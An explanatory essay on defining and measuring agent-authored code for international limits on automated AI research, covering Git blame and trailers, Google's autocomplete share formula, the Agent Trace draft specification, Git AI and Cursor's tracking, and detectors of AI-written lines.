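# Defining agent-authored code when humans and AI agents edit together

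## Why a limit on automated AI research needs a rule about who wrote the code

Agent-authored code is code that an AI agent produced. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with limited human input, for example by editing files and running code. The category matters for proposals to limit AI research by international agreement, because AI systems now do part of that research and much of the work is code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of those companies' new code.

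No agreement in force and no known draft defines agent-authored code. Work on enforcement already covers code inspection, but it doesn't define the term either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Under some of them, AI tools would screen all the code of declared laboratories, auditors would work there full time, and the laboratories would keep records of code changes and hand them over on request. Scher leaves open which research an agreement would restrict, and expects AI systems to conduct a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time one takes effect.

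Suppose an agreement caps the share of a laboratory's research that agents may do, and an inspector arrives to check. She has the codebase and its complete history, with a name and a date on every change. Even so, working out the agents' share is harder than counting, partly because of what the history records and partly because people and agents work on the same text.

### What version control records

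Git, the most widely used version control system, stores the successive states of a project's files as a series of commits. A commit is one saved set of changes. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* shows that each commit has an identifying code, an author's name and email address, a date and a message. A commit also records a committer. The author is the person who originally wrote the work, and the committer is the person who last applied it, for instance a project member who applies an outsider's patch. The message may end with trailers, which are structured lines such as Signed-off-by or Co-authored-by. Some agent tools add a trailer that names the agent.

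In many shared projects, a contributor opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add one or more commits to the codebase. Other people usually review it, and someone then merges it, which means accepting the changes.

Git fills in the author field of each commit with the name and email address a user has entered in the computer's settings, so the field does not show who or what wrote the text. An agent on a researcher's computer therefore commits under the researcher's name unless someone configures it otherwise. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a machine-checkable mathematical proof for which language-model sessions generated all 2,778 commits. Git lists 2,314 of them (83.3%) under human accounts, and 1,990 of those have no trailer that names an agent. In the early phase, the agents used the login details of the machines they ran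 on, and the team set up separate agent accounts and trailers only later. An inspector who relied on the author field would put the agents' share of commits at 16.7%, and one who also read the trailers would put it at 28.4%.

For a finer count she could turn to blame, the function that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Git prints that commit's author name and date beside the line, and the Git manual includes a short command that totals the lines per author. An invented file of three lines shows what such a total is worth. On Monday an agent on Mira Osei's computer writes a function that gradually raises the learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly each training step changes a model. The agent commits the function under Osei's name. On Tuesday Jonas Berg opens the file, changes a 1 to 1.0, and commits. Blame now prints this:

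```
a41c9e2f (Mira Osei  2026-09-07 1) def warmup(step, total):
7be03d15 (Jonas Berg 2026-09-08 2)     frac = min(1.0, step / total)
a41c9e2f (Mira Osei  2026-09-07 3)     return PEAK_RATE * frac
```

Berg is credited with all of line 2 because his commit was the last to change it, though he typed only a decimal point and a zero. Lines 1 and 3 are credited to Osei, who typed nothing, because the agent used her account. The agent wrote everything else in the three lines but is credited with none of them.

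Blame also omits deleted and replaced lines, as documented in the manual. This is a serious gap for research code, because an agent that wrote, ran and deleted a hundred experiments would leave no lines to count, although any commits it made along the way would normally stay in the history.

The inspector also cannot rely on recognising an agent's style. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 code repositories, removed the signatures that identify agents, and trained detectors to separate agent commits from human ones. In a test set where agents had made 5.9% of the commits, the best detector reached a precision of 0.332, so about two in three of the commits it flagged were labelled human. Some of these may have been unsigned agent work, because the data labelled a commit human if it bore no recognised sign of AI or other automation.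 But the detectors relied mostly on long commit messages and large changes, and very little on the code. When they were tested on Claude Code's commits and human commits of similar size, two detectors scored 0.543 and 0.600 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

That leaves the signatures, which are optional. Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor, another coding agent, lets them turn its signature off. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that agent tools should record attribution at commit time, because later detection cannot recover a removed signature.

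### Four kinds of mixed editing

Even if the laboratory kept a faithful log of every keystroke and agent action, the inspector would still have to decide whether some code counts as agent-authored. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) write in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that authorship "is no longer binary", and four common ways of working show why.

Autocomplete suggests the next words or lines while a person types, and the person accepts or ignores them. The person directs the work, but the software may supply most of the characters. A rule about agents would presumably exempt autocomplete, which would give a laboratory a reason to describe agent work as autocomplete. Open-source projects already have similar disputes. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to a media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and more than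 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor replied that he had used AI tools only for autocompletion. The commits carried no agent signature, and the available evidence does not show who was right.

A person may also edit an agent's draft, which produces one form of mixed code (the other is human code edited by an agent). Participants in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had difficulty telling generated code from their own, and one complained about generated text landing among lines he had not yet committed. A tool that tracks each line has to define how much editing turns an agent's line into a person's. *Tracybot* (2026), which traces generated lines back to their prompts, keeps the attribution of a changed block if the similarity score between its old and new versions is above 0.75. Users can change this threshold, and raising it attributes more lines to people, so an inspector's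 count of agent-written lines would depend partly on the setting.

Often a person writes none of the code and only approves an agent's pull request. They may have read every line and run the tests, or only glanced at the summary, and the merge history can look the same in both cases. Nominal approval is approval without enough examination to affect the outcome. Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output meaningless when the approver doesn't understand it. Reviewers seem aware of the problem. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 29.3% chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one.

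Refactoring, where an agent changes the structure of human code but not its behaviour, can cause the opposite error. An agent that renames a variable throughout a file and commits under its own account becomes the last editor of every line it changed, even though a person devised the method. Git offers partial remedies. One option traces copied passages to their original file, another ignores changes in spacing, and newer versions let the user exclude specific commits. These options work where the old text survives in recognisable form, but they can do little if the agent has rewritten the person's method from scratch.

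### Line, commit and decision

Part of the confusion comes from asking several questions at once. An attribution unit is what a rule assigns an author to. It could be a line, a commit, or a decision, and each corresponds to a different question.

An inspector who counts lines wants to know who produced the text. Lines are the natural unit for autocomplete and edited drafts, but attributing them requires records made by the code editor or the agent at the time of writing, because Git keeps only the result.

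Counting commits shows who submitted each change. It is the easiest count because every project that uses Git already has the data, but it is coarse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one pull request may combine human scaffolding, a generated implementation, generated tests and later human repairs, and that a single label on the request doesn't show this mix. A marker on every line is more precise but clutters the display and depends on the editor. Trailers last longer, but programmers detach them from the code when they squash several commits into one or copy a change elsewhere. Commits also vary greatly in size, so a commit with Berg's two characters counts as much as one with a new training system.

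The remaining question is who chose the work. A research decision is a choice about what to investigate, which experiment to run, how to read the result or whether to adopt the change. Some organisations already assign authorship to whoever directs the work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), which deals with software under nuclear quality-assurance rules, treats the human who directs the activity as the author, however much of the code an agent produces. It does so because the rules require someone other than the originator to verify the work, so the originator must be identifiable. If a treaty used the same principle, agents could write every line of code in a laboratory and none of it would count as agent-authored, so long as a person directed them.

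Git has no field for recording decisions, and other records of them can be misleading. The nuclear software team linked session logs to its commits and found that AI-generated summaries of those logs shortened or obscured the agent's decision process.

Counting by line, commit or decision gives three different answers for the three-line file. If we count lines and have an accurate record of who typed them, nearly all of the file is the agent's. If we count commits by their author field, Osei and Berg each have one. If we count decisions, the answer depends on whether Osei asked for a gradual rise in the learning rate or the agent tried it on its own initiative, and the file doesn't show which.

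### What a restriction might be for

The choice of unit should depend on the purpose of the restriction. Proposals to limit automated research have at least three purposes, which they do not always separate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes similar distinctions in measurement, with separate metrics for the extent of automation, the rate of AI progress and changes in oversight.

One purpose of such a limit is to slow AI progress. The draft agreement that Scher uses as a model aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and it restricts research mainly according to how likely that research is to advance frontier capabilities. Authorship is secondary to this aim, since a better training method speeds up AI whether a person or an agent found it. Agents matter because a laboratory can copy them at will and so multiply its research labour. The relevant quantity is therefore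 how much useful work agents do. Lines of code are a poor proxy for this, because one changed line in a training method may be worth more than a thousand lines of tests. Precision also has a drawback. In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, one respondent objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it.

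Another purpose of such a limit is to keep people in charge of research choices. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, supported this in 2024 by calling for no AI system to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". For this purpose, the decision seems to be the right unit to measure, and who typed the code hardly matters. A laboratory would comply if its agents wrote all the code for experiments that people chose, but not if agents chose the experiments, even if people wrote and committed every line.

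A restriction might instead aim to preserve human understanding of the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing individual contributions, which they define by purpose and effect rather than by size or how they were produced. An auditor picks a contribution and asks the people responsible to explain its design, behaviour and results without an AI's help. If they fail, development of that contribution stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they have remedied the failure. The auditors need not examine every contribution, because if a quarter of them would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one.

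Such an audit doesn't need to determine who wrote the code. Code passes if the team can explain it between them and fails if they can't, whether an agent or a human wrote it. When the person who built a system has left the organisation, Bodkin and colleagues would require those who extend it to show within a fixed period that they understand it, and suggest two months for important systems.

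## Autocomplete and Google's count of accepted characters

A cap on the agents' share of the work, unlike an audit of understanding, depends on who wrote the code, so its drafters must decide how to treat autocomplete. Google is a useful test case because its engineers have published their formula for measuring it.

### How a suggestion enters a file

Before language models, editors drew their code completions from rule-based engines that analysed the structure of the codebase, according to Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*. A language model instead bases its suggestions on the code around the cursor and recent edits in other open files. In Google's internal editor, a suggestion may be a few words or several lines long. The programmer can accept all of it with one key press, and some editors also let her accept one word at a time. She may later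 rename a variable in the accepted text or delete half of it.

A Git commit doesn't record which characters a person typed and which came from autocomplete. If Jonas Berg types "Bu" and accepts the editor's offer of "Build", Git stores the same five letters as if he had typed them all. Google's editor evidently does record the difference, because *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes training the completion model on engineers' keystroke-by-keystroke editing history.

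### The formula and its denominator

The formula appears in a Google Research post by Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), *AI in software engineering at Google*:

```
AI share = accepted characters / (accepted characters + typed characters)
```

In June 2024 the share was 50%, meaning engineers accepted as many characters from autocomplete as they typed. The formula leaves out pasted text, so the figure does not mean that AI wrote half of Google's code.

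Suppose Berg types 400 characters in a morning and accepts suggestions that add another 600. The AI share is 600 divided by 1,000, or 60%. He also pastes in 500 characters from another file, and if the denominator includes them, the share drops to 40%. In the afternoon he deletes 300 of the characters he accepted. Neither figure changes, because the formula counts characters when the programmer accepts them and has no term for deletion. An inspector who counted only the text still in the file would get lower figures:

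| | Pasted text left out | Pasted text included |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted text | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 600 / 1,500 = 40% |
| Accepted text still in the file | 300 / 700 = 43% | 300 / 1,200 = 25% |

All four figures describe the same day's work. Deletion can also distort the count in the other direction. If a programmer types a line, deletes it and types it again, the count of typed characters includes that line twice.

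Google's engineers have since changed the denominator. Tabachnyk and colleagues use a version that includes pasted text, except for whole-file pastes and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. Over four weeks in March 2025, the AI share was 28.7% by this count and 70.6% with all pastes excluded. These figures imply that about 59% of the characters in the newer count were pasted, 29% came from accepted suggestions, and engineers typed 12%.

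There are reasons both to include pastes and to leave them out. A block that a programmer moves from one file to another isn't new work, so it arguably shouldn't count. But she may also have pasted the text from a chatbot. The newer formula would add that text to the denominator but not the numerator, so AI-written code would lower the AI share. The size limit also makes the result depend on how text is pasted. If Berg pastes 1,200 characters at once, his AI share stays at 60%, but if he pastes them in two halves, it falls to 27%.

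The share also depends on how quickly the editor responds. Google's engineers began storing the model's recent answers and reusing them as the programmer kept typing, instead of always requesting a new one. Programmers saw more suggestions and accepted a larger proportion of them, and the AI share rose by 41% in relative terms. An inspector who saw only the share might conclude that AI had taken over more of the work, but the model's task was the same, and the main change was that suggestions arrived in time to be useful.

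### The company-wide figures

Google's executives have given the public a separate series of figures. On Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024) in October, management said that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. In August 2025, Fitzpatrick (2025) wrote in *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter* that AI "helps generate" 30% of new code. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, chief executive Pichai (2026) said in April that 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous fall. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* both presented 25%, 50% and 75% as a single trend.

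Management's public figures don't fit the 2024 formula. Google's engineers reported 50% in June 2024 and its management reported just over 25% that October, but AI use is unlikely to have halved in four months. The treatment of pastes may explain the gap. With pastes included, the engineers' figure for March 2025 was 28.7%, which falls between the public figures for October 2024 and August 2025. Management may therefore have taken its early figures from the newer formula. This is an inference from the numbers, and the public statements are some evidence against it, because they refer to code that engineers had reviewed, whereas the formula counts characters in the editor before review.

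The later figures are harder to interpret. The share Google reports publicly rose by about five points in the ten months to August 2025, and then by 20 points within a few months. The spread of agents or a new definition could explain the jump. Google has not published a formula that covers agents, and its autocomplete formula does not suit them because an agent edits files directly. The agent's text is neither typed nor pasted, and nobody accepts it as a suggestion in the editor. To include such text, Google would have had to add a term to the formula or treat approval of the whole change as acceptance.

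Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) gives one second-hand hint about the method. The blog post, by a company that sells coding tools, quotes Paige Bailey of Google, who describes the figure of more than 50% as a share of the code that engineers check in each week, that passes review and that nobody rolls back. If this is right, the public figure leaves out text that programmers delete before submitting their work. The formula for autocomplete would count that text. But her description doesn't give the unit, and a vendor's blog is weak evidence for another company's accounting.

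Management's wording also changed. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, in February 2026, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi attributed about 50% of the company's code to "agents, coding agents". In April, Pichai went back to "AI-generated" and wrote that Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows". Ashkenazi may have been using "agents" loosely for all AI tools, so the agents' own share in February could have been far below 50%. Google has not disclosed that share, which is the number that matters for a rule about agents.

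Google has also not said whether the 75% refers to characters, lines or whole changes, how it classifies a change that an engineer and an AI tool both worked on, or how much of the total still comes from autocomplete. Two laboratories could both report 75%, one because its researchers accept many short suggestions and the other because its agents write code overnight. More recently, The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reported that some Google teams shipped 35% more code with the company's Gemini 4 Argon model, but that figure measures output regardless of who or what wrote the code.

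### If the rule counts autocomplete

The simplest rule would count all AI-written text, including autocomplete, as the work of agents. An inspector would not have to distinguish between tools, and a laboratory would gain nothing by describing agent work as autocomplete. Supporters could also argue that autocomplete already changes the programmer's role. Chandra and Tabachnyk observe that with AI suggestions "the code author increasingly becomes a reviewer", a description that would also fit someone supervising an agent.

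However, this rule would capture most ordinary typing. In March 2025, autocomplete supplied 70.6% of the characters that Google's engineers entered without pasting. If a treaty capped that measure at 50%, a laboratory with the same habits would exceed the cap without running any agents.

Those engineers were still closely involved in writing the code. The average accepted suggestion added 62 characters, about a line of code, and engineers accepted only 45% of the suggestions that counted towards the acceptance rate. Tabachnyk and colleagues place these features in the first of three stages of AI assistance, in which AI speeds up an engineer's work on some tasks. AI completes individual tasks under supervision in the second stage and takes charge of whole stretches of development in the third.

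Counting autocomplete also seems a poor fit if the limit is meant to slow AI progress or keep people in charge. Autocomplete saves Berg time by finishing his lines, but it doesn't give the laboratory an extra researcher, and he still chooses what to build. The case for counting it is stronger if the aim is to preserve human understanding, because people may accept lines they haven't thought through.

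### If the rule leaves autocomplete out

A rule that exempts autocomplete has to distinguish suggestions from tasks, and some of Google's tools are hard to classify. In Transform Code, an engineer selects some code and types an instruction, such as "add tests" or "fix". The average instruction is 37 characters long. The editor then proposes changes, sometimes across several files, and the engineer accepts or rejects them. Transform Code takes instructions as an agent does, but it waits for approval like autocomplete, and Google intends it for small changes. Tabachnyk and colleagues expect autocomplete to expand too, by suggesting follow-up edits away from the cursor.

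A definition could use the length of a suggestion to separate autocomplete from agent-authored code. Google already limits each completion to 128 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, but it does so to control delay and cost, so the limit could rise as models become faster and cheaper. A fixed legal limit would also be easy to avoid, because a tool could split a 2,000-character function into ten suggestions of 200 characters, and the programmer could accept them all with ten key presses. A more serious problem for research code is that a length rule would treat an agent's short edits as autocomplete, even when an agent might have run experiments all night before changing a single number in a training script.

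The rule could instead depend on whether the tool can change a file before a person approves the change. Acting without a keystroke would be too loose a test, because autocomplete offers suggestions unasked, whereas an agent usually starts from an instruction. Autocomplete can't change a file without approval, but a laboratory could set its agents to request approval for every edit, and they would then be exempt too. Approval may also be nominal, because a person can accept one word or a rewrite of 40 files with a single keystroke, without reading either.

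The best of these tests is probably whether the tool runs code. An agent typically runs a program, reads the errors and revises its work, while ordinary autocomplete only predicts text. Running code can also leave records on the laboratory's machines that an inspector could check. But the test would miss an agent that wasn't allowed to run code, even if it rewrote a whole training system. An editor that compiled each suggestion before displaying it would also wrongly count as an agent.

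People can also run the code themselves. Chandra and Tabachnyk mention a Google feature that predicts fixes for build failures, which occur when code does not compile or fails its checks. An engineer could start a build, accept the proposed fix and build again. After 20 rounds, the engineer and the feature would together have done much the same work as an agent, with the engineer contributing little beyond keystrokes. A test based on who runs the code would treat all of the code as human work assisted by autocomplete.

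A drafter might do better to count the steps, such as edits, searches or test runs, that a tool takes between human inputs. This measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of an agent, and it would cover an agent that only edits files. It would still miss code produced while an engineer approves every step without reading it, and someone would have to decide how many steps are enough. It would also require a log of each session.

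Products would probably change enough to make any boundary set in a treaty outdated. As a precaution, the treaty could require laboratories to report each tool's output separately, along with how often people intervened. Google could probably do some of this already, since its engineers publish separate acceptance rates for autocomplete and Transform Code. If the boundary later moved, an inspector could reclassify a tool and recalculate the agents' share from the existing records.

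## Agent drafts edited by people, recorded line by line in Agent Trace

Once a person edits a tool's output, knowing that the tool counts as an agent no longer settles who wrote the code. An inspector who counts lines then needs a record of what the agent wrote and how people later changed it. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification that the maker of the Cursor editor published in January, proposes a common format for such records.

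Cursor wants compliant tools from any company to be able to read and write the records. The records should cover whole files or individual lines, be readable by people without special software, and let companies add their own fields. Cursor deliberately leaves out legal ownership and copyright, the training data behind a model's output, and the quality of the code. Leaving out ownership suits a treaty, because a count of agents' work shouldn't change when the code's copyright is transferred.

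The format has four contributor types. `human` means a developer wrote the code directly, and `ai` means an AI generated it. `mixed` covers both AI output edited by a person and human code edited by an AI. `unknown` is for code whose origin nobody can determine. There is no separate type for agents, so a function written by an agent and a line a programmer accepted from autocomplete would both count as `ai`. A treaty that exempted autocomplete would need tool makers to record the difference in an extra field.

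### What a record contains

Cursor's example record describes an edit to two files. These are its main fields for the first file:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | A Git commit code beginning a1b2c3d4 | The version of the project to which the line numbers refer |
| Tool | Cursor 2.4.0 | The program that made the record |
| File | src/utils/parser.ts | The file's place in the project |
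| Conversation | A web link | The exchange with the AI that produced the lines |
| Contributor | `ai` | One of the four types |
| Model | anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | The model's maker and name |
| Line range | 42 to 67 | The first and last lines the AI wrote |
| Content hash | murmur3:9f2e8a1b | A short code computed from the text of those lines |

The conversation link could help an inspector who counts decisions, because the prompts may show who chose the change. But the link in the example leads to Cursor's servers, so the inspector would need the company's permission or a legal right of access.

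The content hash lets a tool recognise the lines after someone moves them, since the same text always produces the same hash. But one hash covers the whole range, so changing a single character in any line would normally change the hash, and the tool could no longer match any of the lines.

Most of these fields are optional. A valid record needs only a version number, an identifier, a time, and a list of files with line ranges. Cursor's minimal example marks lines 1 to 50 of a file as AI-generated without naming a revision, a model or a conversation. A treaty would have to require more than that. It would also need protection against tampering, because the format has no field for a digital signature and a laboratory could edit its records undetected. A smaller problem is that the draft's formal schema accepts only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so it would reject Cursor's own examples,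 which use 0.1.0.

### From a line back to its record

To find out who wrote a line, Cursor recommends three steps:

1. Use blame to find the commit that last changed the line.
2. Find the trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range in the record that contains the line.

Suppose the inspector asks about line 50 of the example file, and nobody has changed the file since the agent's commit. Blame returns commit a1b2c3d4. The record for that commit has a range from line 42 to line 67, so Claude Opus 4.5 wrote line 50.

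Now suppose Jonas Berg adds 20 lines at the top of the file, so the same line becomes line 70. Blame still names the agent's commit, because Berg moved the line without changing it, but 70 falls outside the recorded range. The tool must first convert 70 back to 50. Git can supply the original line number, but Cursor's instructions use the same letter for both positions and don't mention the conversion.

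Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026) describes a small test by a developer at a software company. Claude Code wrote the first six lines of a file, and the developer then added a function below them. The recorded line range still pointed to the agent's lines. If the developer had inserted text between those lines, the range would have been wrong, because nothing updates the record after a human edit. A content hash is supposed to help when lines shift, but the sample program Cursor supplies with the specification doesn't produce one.

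Classmethod identifies another problem that affects Git in particular. An agent edits a file before anyone commits the change, so the sample program can't record the new commit's ID and stores the ID of the latest existing commit instead. Git blame would later show the new commit, so an inspector who followed the three steps literally would find no matching record.

### Five edits and a formatter

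The agent writes lines 42 to 67, 26 lines in all. Berg then changes five of them. Finally, a formatter, a program that standardizes spacing and line breaks, changes all 26.

After Berg's edits, a careful tool would mark 21 lines as `ai` and five as `mixed`. Cursor doesn't specify how mixed lines should count towards a total. The agent's share of the 26 lines is 100% if mixed lines count as AI, 81% if they count as human, and 90% if each counts as half.

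The formatter makes the result much less certain. Blame now names the formatter's commit for every line, and the specification has no contributor type for ordinary software, although one of its examples lists a formatter in the optional metadata. Tools could reasonably handle this in several ways:

| Stage | Mixed counts as AI | Mixed counts as half | Mixed counts as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes 26 lines | 100% | 100% | 100% |
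| Berg changes five | 100% | 90% | 81% |
| Formatter runs, and the tool keeps the earlier labels | 100% | 90% | 81% |
| Formatter runs, and the tool marks every line as mixed | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| The agent runs the formatter, and the tool credits the agent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tool might also not record the formatter's commit. The lookup would then fail for all 26 lines, and the inspector would have to treat them as `unknown`. A step that changed only the layout could therefore leave the agent's share anywhere from 0% to 100%, or make it impossible to calculate.

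Part of the trouble is that `mixed` doesn't record the proportion of human to AI work. A line would get the same label whether Berg corrected a typing error or rewrote all of it except the closing bracket. Tools may also apply the label to smaller or larger ranges. A tool that marked the whole range as mixed after Berg's five edits would give shares of 100%, 50% and 0% before the formatter ran.

The label also doesn't show who edited whose code. It applies both when Berg corrects the agent's function and when the agent renames a variable in Berg's, although these are nearly opposite cases for a rule about agents' work. Earlier records might show who wrote the first version, if the laboratory kept them.

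Counting mixed lines as human would make a cap easy to evade, since a laboratory could have its staff change something trivial in every line. Counting them as half AI would only weaken the incentive to do this, because a codebase that agents had written entirely could still be counted as 50% AI. There is also no evidence that people contribute half of a typical mixed line. Counting them as AI would prevent this evasion, but it would credit agents with human code whenever they rename a variable.

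A treaty could instead require laboratories to report both extremes. After Berg's edits, the agent's share would be between 81% and 100%. The range may often be much narrower. A sample commit in the documentation of Git AI, an extension to Git that tracks AI-written lines, is 92% AI, 2% mixed and 6% human, so the AI share is between 92% and 94%, depending on how the mixed lines are counted. If the range were wide, the inspector would know that the treatment of mixed lines mattered and that she should look at the underlying edits.

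Unknown lines also need a rule. If they counted as human-written, a laboratory could lower its agents' share of the code by losing its records. Presuming that unknown lines are AI-written would give the laboratory a reason to keep its records, though code from before the treaty would need an exemption.

### Rebases, storage and scripts

A rebase reapplies existing commits on top of a newer version of the project. The text may stay the same, but Git gives each commit a new ID, so a trace record with the old ID no longer matches a commit in the project's current history. Merges that combine several commits into one cause the same problem. Cursor doesn't prescribe a solution. It expects open-source projects to try different approaches and may revise the specification in response.

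Classmethod's developer used Jujutsu, a version control system in which each change keeps its identifier after a rebase. That helps, but the record still loses its target when someone folds one change into another. If someone splits a change in two, the specification has no rule for which part the record should be attached to.

Cursor also lets whoever implements the format decide where to store the records. They could use a local file, Git notes (text that Git attaches to a commit separately from its message), or a database. A company that wants to understand its own code can choose whichever is convenient. For an inspector, though, a file on a researcher's laptop would be much weaker evidence than a copy that the laboratory couldn't delete.

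The draft is firmer about scripts. An agent asked to change a thousand files may write a short program to do it instead of editing each file directly. Cursor says the agent still gets credit for the program's output, and suggests comparing the files before and after the program runs. Without such a rule, a laboratory could exclude most of its agents' work from the count by having them edit files through scripts.

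The same rule produced the last row of the table above. If the agent ran the formatter as a command and the tool compared the files before and after, the tool would credit the agent with all 26 lines, including the five that Berg had changed. The comparison also works only if the tool detects when the script runs. If Berg ran the agent's script himself a week later, a tool that monitored only agent sessions would not record the run, and blame would show his name.

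### Reported lines and matched lines

Tools differ in how they establish that an AI wrote a line, and Git AI relies on the agents to report it. Each time a supported agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks a person's edits between agent runs as human. When someone commits the code, Git AI saves the line ranges in a Git note. After a rebase or a similar operation, it copies the attribution to the new commits, typically within a tenth of a second.

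Cursor has a separate system for its business customers, which it doesn't present as part of Agent Trace. According to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*, the editor stores a signature of every line that its autocomplete or agent suggests. When the same user later commits code, it compares the committed lines with the stored signatures. Matching lines count as written by Cursor's AI, and the rest go into a category called "Other".

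Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* gives an example of a commit with 120 added lines. Autocomplete supplied 50 of them, the agent supplied 40, and the other 30 matched neither. AI wrote 75% of the added lines, and the agent wrote 33%.

The 30 remaining lines are harder to interpret, because Cursor has no mixed category and gets that number by subtracting the AI lines from the total. They could include lines that people typed, AI lines that people edited before committing, and code from another company's agent. JetBrains' *AI activity and impact* describes a similar formula for the company's programming tools, in which AI-generated lines are divided by the sum of AI-generated and human lines.

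The two methods could give very different results for the 26 lines. Git AI records which lines a person overrode and, according to its documentation, does not reattribute lines to a human because of formatting, so it should still credit the agent with at least 21. In Cursor's system, Berg's five lines would probably fail to match. Cursor acknowledges that automatic formatting can invalidate the signatures, so if the formatter ran before the commit, the other 21 might fail too, which would reduce the agent's share to zero.

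Git AI can't follow a file renamed with Git's rename command or track bulk rewrites of a project's history. It also depends on agents continuing to report in a form it recognises. Git AI's *Changelog* records that changes to GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor each "silently left AI edits untracked" until the developers updated Git AI. In projects with about 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes failed to reach the shared codebase, and the developers built an alternative store for them. A large AI laboratory could plausibly run into the last two problems without intending to cheat.

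Software updates can also change the shares. In October 2025, Git AI warned that formatters might turn an AI attribution into a human one, but it now says it prevents this. Cursor did not track its background agents or its command-line tool as recently as May 2026, but now tracks both. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a user reported that the dashboard's figure for October 2025 had risen to about 40% from the 18% they remembered. The reply said that Cursor had refined the calculation, and that filters and formatting could also affect the number. This is one person's recollection, but a treaty that capped the share would have to specify the version of the method as well as the percentage.

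Ownership is also a concern. Git AI is now part of OpenAI, according to the project's website, and NDTV Profit's *Taking On Microsoft’s GitHub?* reports that SpaceX owns Cursor. Any limit on automated AI research would presumably apply to OpenAI, so an inspector would need to check the recording software independently before relying on it. Git AI's published source code would make that easier.

### Who uses the format

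Agent Trace has prominent supporters but is still a draft, at version 0.1.0. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) announced the company's support in January and listed Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI, Google's agent Jules, Amp and OpenCode as other supporters. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, hopes that links to past conversations will help agents understand existing code and give managers better dashboards. It doesn't discuss outside inspection, where a laboratory close to a legal cap would have a reason to falsify its data. A company that collects data for its own use has little reason to do so.

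In April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) saw "early signals of adoption" for Agent Trace, pointing to support from Cline and OpenCode and describing Git AI as an implementation. It rated the specification "Assess" and advised teams adopting coding agents to look into tools that use it. In June, Classmethod found no standard program for reading the records and no built-in support in Git or Jujutsu. Git AI claims that hundreds of engineering teams use its software, but it promotes its own standard based on Git notes, so that number doesn't measure how many use Agent Trace.

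### If nobody kept a record

Without a record, the inspector would have to use the code itself to infer who wrote each line. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) of the bank Capital One tested how well software can do this. They needed realistic files in which they knew the origin of every line. They started with 4,814 Python files from a collection released in 2019, before language models were in general use for programming, and treated all of the code as human-written.

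A language model then selected passages in each file and replaced them with comments describing what the missing code should do. Next, it wrote new code from those comments. Surviving original lines kept the label "Human", and new lines received the label "AI". The researchers varied how much of a file the model was to replace, from 10% to 100%, and left a tenth of the files unchanged so that a detector couldn't rely on every file containing AI code. They repeated the process with three models. The dataset has 10,488 file versions and 2.8 million lines, of which AI wrote 17%.

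Patterson and colleagues tried two existing detectors. One of them, DroidDetect, is a model trained on examples of human and AI code. In files altered by the model GPT-OSS-120b, it caught 99.4% of the AI lines, excluding trivial ones such as comments and lone brackets. But its precision was 0.266, meaning that about 73% of the lines it flagged were human. In files altered by Llama 4 Scout, about 94% were. DroidDetect seems to have caught the AI lines by flagging almost everything.

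AIGCode Detector makes small changes to a piece of code and measures how much they lower the probability a language model assigns to it, because AI-written text tends to lose more probability than human text. It achieved the benchmark's best F1 scores, 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for blocks of consecutive lines by the same author, but both came from trivial lines. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall, the proportion of AI lines that a detector finds. On nontrivial lines, the detector's best score for single lines was 0.53.

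Even these scores may overstate AIGCode Detector's ability. Its F1 doesn't match what the usual formula gives for its reported precision and recall, whereas DroidDetect's does, probably because the researchers averaged AIGCode Detector's results over human and AI lines. If so, random guessing would give a recall of about 0.5, and the detector's recall ranged from 0.49 to 0.57.

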